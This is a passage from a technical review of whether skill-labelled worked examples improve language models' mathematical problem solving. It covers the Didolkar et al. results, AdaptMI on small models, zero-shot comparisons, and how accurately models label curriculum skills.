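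GPT-4's judgements may also be unreliable. It is judging its own solutions, and may overlook the same mistakes it tends to make. The prompt includes the correct answer, so GPT-4 can tell that a solution went wrong, but not where. One of the four sample judgements in the prompt also contains a mistake. The solution being judged has the lines y = 2x − 3 and y = 17 − 2x crossing at (5, 3.5) instead of (5, 7), but the sample judgement is that the solution has no calculation mistakes.

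Main and secondary skills are also hard to tell apart. One problem is to find the logarithm of 125 to the base ∛5. The answer is 9, because the ninth power of ∛5 is 5³, or 125. GPT-4 answered 3 with both kinds of examples. With skill-matched ones, it correctly stated what a logarithm is and then mishandled the base. Didolkar and colleagues classify this as a main-skill error, but a teacher might call it a secondary-skill error, since the mistake was in handling the cube root. They offer this case and the hexagon problem as evidence that GPT-4 sorts errors well, but two cases are weak evidence for a set of 5,000 problems.

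GPT-4 gave its wrong answer of 12 to the hexagon problem after seeing skill-matched examples. After seeing topic-matched examples, it used the same method but counted the diagonals from each corner correctly and answered 9.

Didolkar and colleagues describe the mistake as a failure in a secondary skill, knowing the properties of a hexagon. The label may have contributed, because examples filed under "counting and number theory" need not include any polygons. The prealgebra list also has a `geometry` label, but the procedure allows only one label per problem. But this is a single pair of answers, and GPT-4 might have made the same mistake with other examples. Skill-matched examples can also raise the overall score even if they cause some mistakes like this one. Later work by He and colleagues found that such losses can be common in small models, which did worse with skill-matched examples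 on problems they could already solve.

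## Which other models and problem sets benefit?

In the main experiments, GPT-4 both labelled and solved the problems. Didolkar and colleagues also tested a weaker solving model on MATH, and GPT-4 on six other sets of word problems. Skill-matched examples helped in both tests, but less than they had helped GPT-4 on MATH. Later results for small models and newer ones are less favourable.

### A weaker model with GPT-4's labels

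The weaker model was Mixtral 8x7B, which could name skills but not merge them. Didolkar and colleagues gave it the MATH test problems with four worked examples each, taken from GPT-4's repository. They also reused GPT-4's labels for the test problems, so Mixtral only wrote solutions in this experiment and never named a skill.

| Examples in the prompt | One attempt | Majority of four attempts |
|---|---|---|
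| Standard | not reported | 28.4 |
| Topic-matched | 26.14 | 30.75 |
| Skill-matched | 28.44 | 32.44 |

With one attempt per problem, Mixtral scored 2.3 points higher with skill-matched examples than with topic-matched ones, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors. With majority voting, the gap was 1.7 points, or 1.8 standard errors. Skill matching did better in all seven subjects with both methods, though by only 0.21 points in probability. Voting helped Mixtral more than skill matching did, adding 4.6 points to the topic-matched score.

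Didolkar and colleagues highlight Mixtral's gain of 4.0 points with skill-matched examples over the standard prompt, when both use voting. As with GPT-4, this larger figure includes any gain from having examples in the right subject.

Didolkar and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4's labels are "broadly comprehensible and useful" to other models. The scores support "useful", but Mixtral's prompts may not have included the labels. The prompt format they print for their code experiments shows a question and a solution for each example, without the skill's name. If the Mixtral prompts had the same format, the labels affected only which examples the researchers included, and the result would be weak evidence about any model's knowledge of its own skills.

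### Six other sets of word problems

For the second test, GPT-4 solved word problems from six older school-level collections, with four examples from GSM8K in each prompt. Didolkar and colleagues matched the examples to each problem by the unmerged skill names, since the merged ones were too coarse. They compared the results with those from ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and from a method in which GPT-4 solves each problem once in words and once as a program, then picks one of the two solutions.

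| Problem set | Problems | Chain of thought | Combined method | Skill-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 91.9 | 93.7 | 92.6 |
| ASDiv | 2,300 | 92.7 | 93.5 | 94.03 |
| SingleOp | 562 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 97.86 |
| SingleEq | 509 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 99.01 |
| AddSub | 395 | 93.9 | 95.7 | 96.71 |
| MultiArith | 600 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 98.17 |

(Didolkar and colleagues give the size of AddSub as 295, but no whole number of correct answers out of 295 makes 96.71 per cent, while 382 out of 395 does.)

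Skill-matched examples beat ordinary chain of thought on all six sets and beat the combined method on four. The gains are small because GPT-4 already solved at least nine problems in ten. The gain over chain of thought is one problem on MultiArith and about 63 problems out of 5,400 across all six sets, with half of that gain in ASDiv. The total gain is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

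It is harder to tell whether the labels caused the gain. Didolkar and colleagues report no scores on these sets for random GSM8K examples. Their own scores have two decimal places and the comparison scores have one, so they may have taken the comparison scores from the earlier paper on the combined method. In that case, a different version of GPT-4 could account for some of the gain.

### Small models

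He and colleagues tested skill-matched examples on five models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. Models of this size can run on a single consumer graphics card. GPT-4o-mini gave each problem up to five labels, and the prompt contained five worked examples, at least one for each label where possible. The first three columns of scores below compare fixed, random and skill-matched examples on MATH:

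| Solving model | Fixed | Random | Skill-matched | AdaptMI | AdaptMI+ | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52.8 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 56.4 | 57.2 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6 | 66.1 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 69.1 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.7 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 75.9 | 76.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8 | 13.7 | 13.4 | 16.2 | 19.8 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2 | 41.3 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 49.4 | 44.1 |

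Scores with skill-matched and fixed examples differed by at most 0.4 points, which is well within chance. On GSM8K, however, skill matching lowered the scores of three of the five models. The smallest Llama model's score fell from 26.8 to 13.4 per cent, and the smallest Qwen model's fell from 71.5 to 66.1.

Small size alone doesn't explain why these models failed to benefit. Qwen2.5 1.5B solved about twice as many MATH problems as Mixtral, and Qwen2.5 7B solved far more than GPT-4 had with its skill-matched examples. Mixtral and that version of GPT-4 date from 2023, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 are from 2024, so differences in training may matter as much as size. The procedure also changed, and a model may learn less about the main skill from five examples spread over several skills than from eight that all share it.

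He and colleagues suspected that skill-matched examples were helping on some questions and hurting on others. To separate the two, they had each model answer every question with fixed examples. A reward model, which is a model trained to judge solutions, then scored each step of the answer between 0 and 1. A question counted as difficult for the solving model if any of these was true:

- the last step scored 0.85 or less;
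- the average over all steps was 0.85 or less;
- any earlier step scored 0.7 or less.

All other questions counted as easy. This rule doesn't require the correct answers, so it could also work on new problems. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on MATH, it caught 92 per cent of the wrong answers, and 70 per cent of the answers it flagged were in fact wrong. The same model's accuracy on the two groups was:

| Questions | Fixed | Random | Skill-matched |
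|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, difficult | 24.1 | 21.9 | 31.2 |
| MATH, easy | 84.6 | 80.1 | 71.8 |
| GSM8K, difficult | 45.2 | 46.1 | 48.0 |
| GSM8K, easy | 96.3 | 90.6 | 83.2 |

Compared with fixed examples on MATH, skill-matched ones gained 7.1 points on difficult questions and lost 12.8 on easy ones. (He and colleagues print these differences as 5.9 and 9.2, which don't match their own scores.)

This comparison exaggerates both effects. A question counted as easy because the model had done well on it with fixed examples. Some of those successes were lucky, so any other prompt would tend to do worse on the easy group and better on the difficult one. Random examples are a fairer comparison because they were not used to sort the questions. Skill-matched examples still scored 9.3 points higher than random ones on difficult MATH questions and 8.3 points lower on easy ones, so the sorting does not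 fully explain the pattern.

He and colleagues also sorted the MATH questions in a way that avoids this problem, by how many attempts Qwen2.5 3B needed to solve each one without examples. Skill-matched examples did worse than fixed ones on questions the model could solve within two attempts and better on the rest. Skill-matched examples also led to longer answers on both groups. When the questions were sorted by MATH's own difficulty ratings instead, the difference between the two kinds of example almost disappeared. The effect seems to depend on how hard a question is for the particular model.

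One of their cases shows how skill-matched examples can mislead a model. A point with two negative coordinates lies 6 units from the x-axis and 15 units from the point (8, 3), and the task is to find the square of its distance from the origin. The second coordinate must be −6, so (x − 8)² = 225 − 81 = 144 and x is either 20 or −4. Only −4 is negative, so the answer is 16 + 36 = 52. Qwen2.5 7B chose the right value of x when given fixed examples. When given skill-matched examples, three of them about distances and midpoints, it did the algebra but ignored the condition that both coordinates are negative.

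He and colleagues turned the rule into a method, *AdaptMI*, which gives the model fixed examples for easy questions and skill-matched examples only for difficult ones. In a second version, *AdaptMI+*, GPT-4o-mini reads the model's failed answer and lists the skills it lacks, and the new examples cover only those skills. On MATH, *AdaptMI* scored between 0.9 and 3.9 points higher than using skill-matched examples for every question, and *AdaptMI+* scored higher still with four of the five models. On GSM8K, the smallest Llama model scored slightly higher with fixed examples than with either version.

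Part of the gain could come from the model getting a second attempt when its first answer looks wrong. He and colleagues checked this by repeating the cycle up to ten times with either random or targeted examples. Scores rose by up to 7.2 points with targeted examples but only fluctuated with random ones, so the choice of examples seems to matter.

However, the method depends on larger models. The reward model has 8 billion parameters, more than any of the models it assists, and *AdaptMI+* also needs GPT-4o-mini. A majority vote over five attempts with fixed examples needs neither, and it came within half a point of *AdaptMI+* on MATH for three of the five models. When GPT-4o-mini wrote hints about the missing skills in place of examples targeting them, Qwen2.5 7B scored about the same as with fixed examples alone.

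### Do strong models still need worked examples?

All the comparisons so far are between different sets of worked examples. Didolkar and colleagues report no score for GPT-4 on MATH without examples, so we can't tell from their results whether it needed them. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether newer open models, including Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, need examples. Their "zero-shot" prompt, which had no examples, contained only the problem and an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

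They first found a fault in the scoring. Widely used scripts for GSM8K take the last number in a model's output as its answer. If a model puts $10 in the box for Weng's wages and then adds that this is her pay for 50 minutes, such a script reads the answer as 50. Worked examples prevent this because the model copies their way of ending a solution, so the score rises even if the mathematics is no better. Once the researchers changed the script to read the boxed number, the zero-shot prompt scored higher than the fixed examples.

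Cheng and colleagues then chose eight examples for each problem by several established methods, such as picking long solutions or a diverse set. The stronger models mostly scored the same as or lower than they did with no examples, and the rare gains were around 0.2 points. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or a larger Qwen model made better examples than the standard ones, but they rarely beat using no examples. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to Qwen2.5 72B. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples and follow the instruction.

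Three older or weaker models, Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, did score clearly higher with examples, even after the scoring was corrected. This fits the gains for Mixtral and the 2023 version of GPT-4, and the lack of a gain for Qwen2.5. But Cheng and colleagues didn't try any selection method that used skill labels, so their study doesn't rule out that skill-matched examples could help a strong model on problems it finds difficult.

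Examples might help reasoning models even less. Developers train these models, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write long solutions in which they try different approaches and check their work. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" its reasoning model's performance and recommends describing the problem directly. The paper gives no figures with this advice, so the size of the loss is unclear. The model already scored 97.3 per cent on a 500-problem subset of MATH, so a better prompt could gain at most about 14 problems there.

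The advice doesn't hold for every task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same model sorted product reviews into five levels from negative to positive. Its accuracy rose from 76.77 per cent with no examples to 91.29 per cent with 30. The line between two neighbouring levels is partly a convention, which the model can learn from examples but can't work out by reasoning alone. Competition problems rarely depend on such conventions.

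### Written descriptions of a skill

A skill label can also be used to look up an explanation of the skill instead of solved problems. In *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, Su, Long and colleagues (2026) wrote 636 such explanations, each describing a method, when it applies, how to carry it out and which mistakes to avoid. They mixed these with about 25,600 documents from the web and tested six open models on several kinds of task.

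Two of the test sets are mathematical. TheoremQA has 747 problems that each apply a known theorem, and CHAMP has 223 competition problems. The table gives each model's accuracy without a skill text, with the right one, and with the top result of a keyword search:

| Solving model | TheoremQA: none | Right text | Top result | CHAMP: none | Right text | Top result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 49.4 | 36.5 | 22.4 | 40.8 | 27.8 |
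| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.6 | 68.5 | 60.1 | 56.5 | 68.6 | 61.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 49.3 | 66.3 | 58.8 | 52.5 | 66.8 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.7 | 69.7 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 70.9 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4 | 71.6 | 68.1 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 61.6 | 65.9 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 68.6 |

The right text raised every model's score on both sets by 4 to 19 points. These gains are larger than those from skill-matched examples, but the comparison favors the right text because people chose it from the annotations that came with each problem. That text also showed which theorem or concept to use, which can be the hardest part of a problem.

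The CHAMP results also make it unclear why the texts help. The top search result was one of the right texts for only about a fifth of the problems, yet adding it improved all six models' scores. For Qwen3 4B it raised the score by 12.5 points, almost as much as the right text did, though with 223 problems the standard error of that gain is about 4.5 points. Some of the other texts may have covered related methods, or the extra material may have changed how the models wrote their solutions.

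These results give little evidence about long reasoning in particular, because Qwen3 models can answer with or without it and Su and colleagues don't report separate scores for the two modes.

They also let models decide whether to open a skill text, and included two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1. Ideally, a model would open a text mainly for tasks it can't solve unaided. GPT-5.4 opened one for 40.2 per cent of the tasks it had failed without help and 34.4 per cent of those it had solved. GLM-5.1 opened one for 41.5 per cent of the tasks it had failed and 45.0 per cent of those it had solved. Over all eight models, the two rates differed by no more than 0.1 points. These figures include coding and medical calculations, and exclude tasks for which none of the right texts was among the 50 search results. Even so, they suggest why *AdaptMI* leaves the decision to a separate reward model.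 In *SkillsInjector*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that giving an agent its whole library of skill texts lowered the average success rate from 40.2 to 24.8 per cent across several sets of agent tasks, including customer service and household chores.

The April 2026 tests by Su and colleagues are the newest of these mathematics results. For GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, Su and colleagues report how often the models opened the texts but not whether the texts improved their answers. None of these studies repeats the original experiment, with a skill catalogue and skill-matched examples, on a current leading model. A repeat would need harder problems than those in MATH, and enough solved problems of the same kind to fill an example repository.

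## Is it the shared skill that helps, or only the likeness of the examples?

Problems with the same skill label often look alike and have solutions of the same form. For the problem of computing sin 210°, GPT-4's label led to a worked example on sin 510°. A model could follow that solution line by line with different numbers and reach the right answer without using the skill the label names. If this is what happens, the label only helps find near copies of a problem, and any other way of finding them should work as well. Didolkar and colleagues describe their examples both as similar to the new question and as illustrating the concepts it requires, but their results don't show which of the two matters.

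Models sometimes seem to copy the form of an example. He and colleagues describe a problem where the best approach is to try small values until one works. With fixed examples, a small model did this and found the answer. When given skill-matched examples, which involved solving equations, it tried some values without success, then switched to solving a system of equations and failed. This is a single case, but it is what we would expect to see if the model copied a form that didn't suit the problem.

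### What each comparison can rule out

Researchers can test the rival explanation by choosing the worked examples in other ways and comparing the scores. Four alternatives are useful:

| Alternative examples | What a higher score with skill-matched examples would rule out | Did the 2024 study include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any varied examples help as much | On GSM8K |
| Topic-matched | Examples from the right subject help as much | On MATH |
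| Similar by embedding | Examples with similar wording help as much | No |
| Chosen with shuffled labels | Any set of examples of one kind helps as much | No |

Random and topic-matched examples usually resemble the new problem less than skill-matched ones do, so a gain over them doesn't settle the question.

Embedding similarity tests likeness more directly. A program picks the solved problems whose embeddings (the encoder's lists of numbers) are closest to that of the new one. For two lists u and v, a common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

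cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. If skill-matched examples help more than the examples with the highest cosines, similar wording can't fully explain the benefit. A tie is harder to interpret because problems with similar wording often need the same skill.

To shuffle the labels, researchers would keep the groups of problems but swap their names, so that a trigonometry problem might get eight examples about logarithms. Those examples would still resemble one another, so the score would show whether a uniform set helps by itself. This wouldn't separate the effect of shared skill from that of likeness to the problem, because the new examples would neither share the problem's skill nor resemble it.

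### The comparison with a learned retrieval method

Didolkar and colleagues compared their labels with one method that uses embeddings, from *Latent Skill Discovery for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). That method finds skills without naming them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.8 per cent with it and 82.03 per cent with skill-matched examples.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple problem. Alice has 10 apples and Bob has 7, and the task is to find how many they have in total. A solver who chooses addition gets 17, and one who chooses subtraction gets 3. They describe this as choosing a hidden skill z for the question Q and then writing a solution R that suits both:

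P(R | Q) = ∫ P(R | z, Q) P(z | Q) dz

The integral adds up the probability of the solution over all the skills that the solver might choose. Xu and colleagues represent a skill as 128 numbers, which they learn with three small neural networks:

- The encoder reads the embeddings of a question and its solution and produces the 128 numbers.
- The decoder tries to reconstruct the solution's embedding from these numbers and the question.
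- The "reasoning policy" learns to predict the numbers from the question alone.

For a new problem, the reasoning policy predicts the 128 numbers. A program then picks the solved problems whose numbers have the highest cosine similarity to the predicted ones, without needing a language model to label anything.

The two scores on GSM8K probably come from different setups. Xu and colleagues report the same figure of 76.8 per cent for GPT-3.5, so Didolkar and colleagues probably copied it, although they don't say so. Xu and colleagues chose from only 1,000 solved problems and put two or four in each prompt (their paper lists three numbers for four tasks, so it's unclear which applies to GSM8K). They also set the temperature to 0, so the model always picked the most probable next word. Didolkar and colleagues chose from the whole training set. They report using eight examples and a temperature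 of 1 for GPT-4, but give no separate settings for GPT-3.5. Neither paper identifies the version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI updated several times.

The 5.2-point gap is about 3.3 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the different setups could account for much of it. A score for random examples in the same setup would help, but Didolkar and colleagues report none for GPT-3.5. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, random examples scored 75.7 per cent, and their own method scored only 1.1 points higher, which is less than one standard error.

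### How well do similar examples work?

Xu and colleagues also tested embedding similarity. Besides GSM8K, they used TabMWP (school problems with tables), Spider (turning questions into database queries) and COGS (turning sentences into logical formulas). GPT-3.5's scores were:

| How the examples were chosen | TabMWP | GSM8K | Spider | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 62.4 | 75.7 | 46.8 | 67.5 |
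| By similar question | 72.3 | 75.6 | 49.9 | 88.5 |
| By learned skill | 78.1 | 76.8 | 53.0 | 94.6 |
| By similar solution | 77.4 | 75.5 | 64.4 | 95.7 |

The last row is only a reference point, because it requires the correct solution to the new problem.

On GSM8K, examples with similar questions or similar solutions did no better than random ones. With three other models, the difference between similar questions and random ones ranged from −1.5 to +1.3 points. GSM8K is therefore a poor place to test whether likeness alone helps, since there is hardly any gain to explain. Xu and colleagues did not test MATH, where the evidence for a gain from skill labels is strongest.

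TabMWP is more informative. Using similar questions as examples raised GPT-3.5's score by 9.9 points, so likeness can help a lot. The learned skill added another 5.8 points, about three standard errors, so similar wording doesn't explain the whole gain. Xu and colleagues claim that their method consistently beats using similar questions. Across four models and four tasks, it did better in 14 of the 16 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one.

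They also had people sort 200 TabMWP problems into 20 skills, such as computing a mean and computing a median. In a two-dimensional plot, the skills overlapped in the embeddings of the questions but were separate in the learned numbers. So, at least in this collection, problems with similar wording can need different skills.

However, a learned skill may capture the form of a solution more than the mathematics in it. During training, the encoder sees the solutions and has to produce numbers that help the decoder reconstruct them. In *LaRS*, a later paper on the same method, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) write that a skill may represent a format or an equation as well as knowledge. On TabMWP, examples with similar solutions did almost as well as those chosen by learned skill. The results are evidence against only the wording of the question mattering, but they are consistent with the model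 copying the form of a solution.

An earlier method, presented in *Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning* (An, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), did use skills written in words. A language model described the skills each problem needs, and an encoder compared these descriptions instead of the problems. On five collections of problems that involve turning ordinary language into formal expressions, this did considerably better than comparing the original problems. It may have helped because a description can leave out names and other details that make unrelated problems look alike. None of the five collections tests mathematics, so the result may not apply to MATH.

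Xu and colleagues object that written descriptions of skills are somewhat arbitrary and depend heavily on the prompt. They report that their learned skills did better than the written ones and halved the number of language-model calls needed to select examples.

### A direct comparison of skill and similarity

A more recent experiment compares examples that share a skill with examples that look similar. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) started from 4,118 school mathematics questions, translated into English. GPT-4.1-mini labelled them with concepts from a list of 480 in New York State's mathematics standards, usually one per question. People wrote this list, so the experiment doesn't test one that a model made for itself.

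The standards also specify which concepts depend on others, such as quadratic equations on linear ones. Cui and colleagues counted one question as a prerequisite of another only if every concept in the first was a prerequisite of some concept in the second. They expected prerequisite examples to help a model that organizes its knowledge as people do.

The test used 1,417 questions, 1,184 of them fill-in-the-blank and 233 multiple-choice. Each had at least three possible same-skill examples and three possible prerequisite examples. The models answered them under five conditions:

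- with no examples;
- with three random questions of the same format;
- with three questions that share at least one concept with the new one;
- with the three most similar questions by embedding;
- with three random prerequisite questions.

All the examples included solutions, and the prompt introduced them as background knowledge. Most kinds of example improved accuracy, and the same-skill and similar ones helped most. Cui and colleagues show the size of those gains only in a chart. For prerequisite examples, they give these changes from the score with no examples:

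| Solving model | Change in points | Approximate change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.56 | 8 fewer |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +0.70 | 10 more |
| Qwen3 80B | +0.50 | 7 more |

If the models were as accurate on these questions as on the full set, the standard errors are between about 1 and 1.6 points, so all three changes could be due to chance. Random examples helped Qwen2.5 32B just as much as prerequisite ones, so its small gain may have nothing to do with the examples' content.

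Cui and colleagues conclude that models benefit mainly from "contextual pattern matching" and not from activating the knowledge a problem requires. They reason that similar examples supply a solution pattern to follow, which prerequisite examples lack even though they supply knowledge. The results are consistent with this explanation but also with others.

A model may gain nothing from prerequisite examples because it already knows the prerequisites. A pupil who can add reliably won't get better at multiplication by reading three solved additions. Qwen3 80B answered 92.5 per cent of the full set correctly, so few of the prerequisites could have been new to it. The experiment also had no human comparison. The researchers had records of students' answers, but no records of students answering with and without prerequisite examples.

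The same-skill examples did help, and they too supply relevant knowledge. Cui and colleagues had predicted that examples of either the same concept or its prerequisites would improve performance, so half of their prediction held. Similar examples also did well, but this doesn't show that the shared skill was irrelevant, because the two methods may often have chosen the same examples. The 4,118 questions cover 480 concepts, or about nine questions per concept on average, far fewer than for a typical label in the MATH catalogue. Questions in such small groups probably resemble one another closely. Cui and colleagues don't report how often the two methods chose the same examples.

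Labelling errors may also have weakened the same-skill condition. The researchers checked 400 questions and found that 79.3 per cent were labelled correctly, so some of the examples probably needed a different skill from the new question. Choosing examples by similarity may still be more practical for someone who only wants better answers, because it needs no labelling model.

### An experiment that would separate the two

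A better test would vary skill and wording independently. A question from Cui and colleagues can serve as an example. Workers plant a tree every 4 metres along one side of a 24-metre road, with no tree at either end, and the task is to count the trees. The road has six gaps, so it has five trees. GPT-4.1-mini labelled the skill as measuring length, but the main difficulty is seeing that there is one fewer tree than gaps.

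Four kinds of worked example would then be possible:

| | Same skill | Different skill |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | Workers plant a tree every 5 metres along a 40-metre road, with none at either end. How many trees? (7) | Workers plant 5 trees an hour along a 40-metre road. How many trees in 6 hours? (30) |
| Different wording | A carpenter saws a 30-foot pole into 6-foot pieces. How many cuts? (4) | Nina reads 12 pages a day. How many pages in a week? (84) |

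If only likeness matters, the example about planting trees by the hour should help more than the one about sawing a pole. The tree-planting example might even do harm if the model copies its multiplication. If the shared skill matters, the sawing example should help more, although it involves neither roads nor trees. If both matter, the example about planting a tree every 5 metres should help most.

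Researchers could run this test with the existing MATH repository. For each new problem, they would choose the least similar solved problems that share its label, and the most similar ones with other labels in the same subject. They would have to check these choices by hand because the catalogue's labels overlap.

The test would need about 10,000 answers per condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy, if accuracy is near 50 per cent and the runs are independent. That is twice the size of the MATH test set, though a paired comparison on the same problems could need fewer.

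Even a clear advantage for the pole would not rule out one form of the rival explanation, that the model could be reusing a pattern of steps, because the pole and tree solutions both divide a length and subtract one. But the model would have to carry that pattern over from trees to saw cuts, which is much of what a teacher means by having a skill.

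## How accurate and how stable are the labels?

An experiment that separates shared skill from similar wording needs labels that researchers can rely on. If "measuring length" is the wrong label for the tree-planting question, then the examples filed under it will test the wrong thing. Researchers can check a label in three ways:

- **Agreement:** would an expert in mathematics teaching choose the same label?
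- **Repeatability:** does the same model, or a different one, produce it again?
- **Prediction:** does it help to predict which problems a solver will get wrong?

A label can pass one check and fail another. A model might label every problem about tangents `calculus` on every attempt, which would be repeatable but wrong. Experts might all approve of a label that doesn't help predict who will solve the problem.

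### Agreement with experts

A model's labels can be checked against school curricula, because teachers and publishers have already matched many problems to official lists of skills. Lucy, August and colleagues (2024), in *MathFish*, collected about 9,900 problems that two publishers of free teaching materials had labelled with American school standards. GPT-4 Turbo first chose broad areas for each problem, then narrower groups within them, and finally individual standards, with no limit on how many it chose.

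*Scaling Item-to-Standard Alignment with Large Language Models* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Razavi and Powers, 2025) used an easier task. Each of its 1,521 mathematics questions, for kindergarten to grade 5, had exactly one correct skill, and GPT-4o-mini chose from the skills for the question's grade. In the two-stage method of Cui and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini was given a question with its solution, picked from 148 groups of concepts, and then picked concepts from the groups it had picked.

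| Study | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy and colleagues | Any number of 385 standards | 4.8% exactly right, 50.2% with at least one right |
| Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues | One of 12 to 31 skills | 69% right (58 to 81% by grade) |
| Cui and colleagues, sample problems from the standards | Any number of 480 concepts | 59% right (192 of 325) |
| Cui and colleagues, school questions | Any number of 480 concepts | 79.3% confirmed (317 of 400) |

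Cui and colleagues checked the labels differently for their two results. For the school questions, they looked at the model's label and judged whether it was correct. For the sample problems, they compared the label with the concept that each problem was written to illustrate. GPT-4.1-mini chose a wrong concept for 74 of the sample problems and no concept for 59. Accepting a plausible label is easier than choosing the same one independently, but the sample problems may also have been harder to label.

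One label that Cui and colleagues present as accurate suggests that their check was lenient. In the problem, a car leaves A at 8:00 and drives at 40 km/h towards B, 350 km away. Two hours later, another car leaves B for A at 50 km/h, and the task is to find when they meet. By 10:00 the first car has covered 80 km, leaving 270 km between them. They approach each other at 90 km/h, so they meet three hours later, at 13:00. GPT-4.1-mini labelled the skill as solving "two-step word problems", but this solution has more than two steps, and the label leaves out its main idea, adding the speeds.

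GPT-4 Turbo scored 4.8 per cent partly because its whole set of labels for a problem had to match the publisher's. The model chose 3.05 standards per problem on average and the publishers chose 1.66, so at most 54 per cent of its labels could have matched the publishers'. The extra labels seem unlikely to be valid ones that the publishers left out. Lucy and colleagues had six teachers review 136 pairings of a problem with a closely related standard that its publisher had not listed, and the teachers accepted only three.

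However, the teachers applied a strict rule that a problem matches a standard only if it lets students learn everything the standard describes, so an addition problem doesn't match a standard on adding and subtracting. This is different from asking which skill a solution requires. In one *MathFish* problem, students work out 90 − 45, 270 − 45 and similar differences in their heads. The publisher's label concerns multiplication, because 270 − 45 is six 45s minus one 45, or 225. GPT-4 rejected that label on the grounds that the problem was about subtraction. Both descriptions fit, but only the publisher's reflects the method students were meant to practise.

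Experts also disagree with one another. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed proportion of matching labels and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) describes a study by Fan and colleagues in which several models and four people labelled a 20-item reading test. The best model reached a kappa of 0.63 against a validated set of labels, which was higher than all four people, and the other models scored below all four. Newer versions of the models scored lower when the researchers repeated the test a year later, so we can't assume that newer models are better at labelling just because they are better at mathematics.

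High agreement may also depend on how well known the list of skills is. According to *From Learning Resources to Competencies* (2026), models tend to do better with widely used lists than with local ones, unless the prompt includes the list or someone adapts the model to it. Results for American school standards may therefore not carry over to a list that a model has just created.

### Near misses and the level of detail

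Many wrong labels are close to the right one. In *MathFish*, 80.5 per cent of the standards that GPT-4 chose were in the same broad area as the publisher's, and 44.9 per cent were from the same school grade. When Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini name five skills instead of one, the right skill was among them for 88 per cent of the mathematics questions.

They also tested near misses directly, by asking the model whether a given skill matched a question. For a question about naming the fraction at a point on a number line, the correct skill is understanding fractions on a number line, and the near miss is expressing whole numbers as fractions. In its worst grade, GPT-4o-mini rejected only 45 per cent of the near misses in mathematics.

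Similar wording is a poor guide to the right skill. A program that picked the skill whose description had the highest embedding similarity to the question was right for 42 per cent of the mathematics questions, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. When the program first narrowed the list to the 15 most similar skills, GPT-4o-mini chose the right one 77 per cent of the time.

More precise definitions help too. In *Automate Knowledge Concept Tagging on Math Questions with LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) had models judge whether questions matched 12 concepts from grades 1 to 3. All the models improved when an expert added definitions that stated what each concept did and didn't cover. A catalogue of short names leaves this information out, and a name like "consecutive carry in multiplication" is hard to understand without it. The concept applies to 38 × 9, for example, because 8 ×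 9 is 72, which carries 7, and 3 × 9 + 7 is 34, which carries 3.

A label can also be correct but too broad or too narrow. Le and Abel (2025), in *Automated Skill Decomposition Meets Expert Ontologies*, measured this with workplace skills. They took 288 broad skills from European and French job classifications, had seven models split each one into narrower skills, and compared the results with the experts' lists. A program pairs each of the model's skills with at most one of the experts' so that the total embedding similarity, Σ, is as high as possible. For p skills from the model and q from the experts, the score is

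precision = Σ / p  recall = Σ / q  F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A second version of the score also accounts for the level of detail. It multiplies each similarity by 1 if the model's skill matches the expert's skill itself, by 0.5 if it matches something narrower within that skill, and by 0 otherwise.

In their illustration, the experts divide the broad skill of data analysis into data cleaning, exploratory analysis, statistical modelling, data visualization and SQL querying. A model lists exploratory analysis, data visualization, SQL, machine learning modelling and Python scripting. Suppose the similarities of the five pairs are 1, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The first score is their average, 3.9 ÷ 5, or 0.78. Machine learning is a narrower skill within statistical modelling, so its 0.8 becomes 0.4. Python scripting matches no skill in the experts' list, so its 0.2 becomes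 0. The second score is 3.3 ÷ 5, or 0.66.

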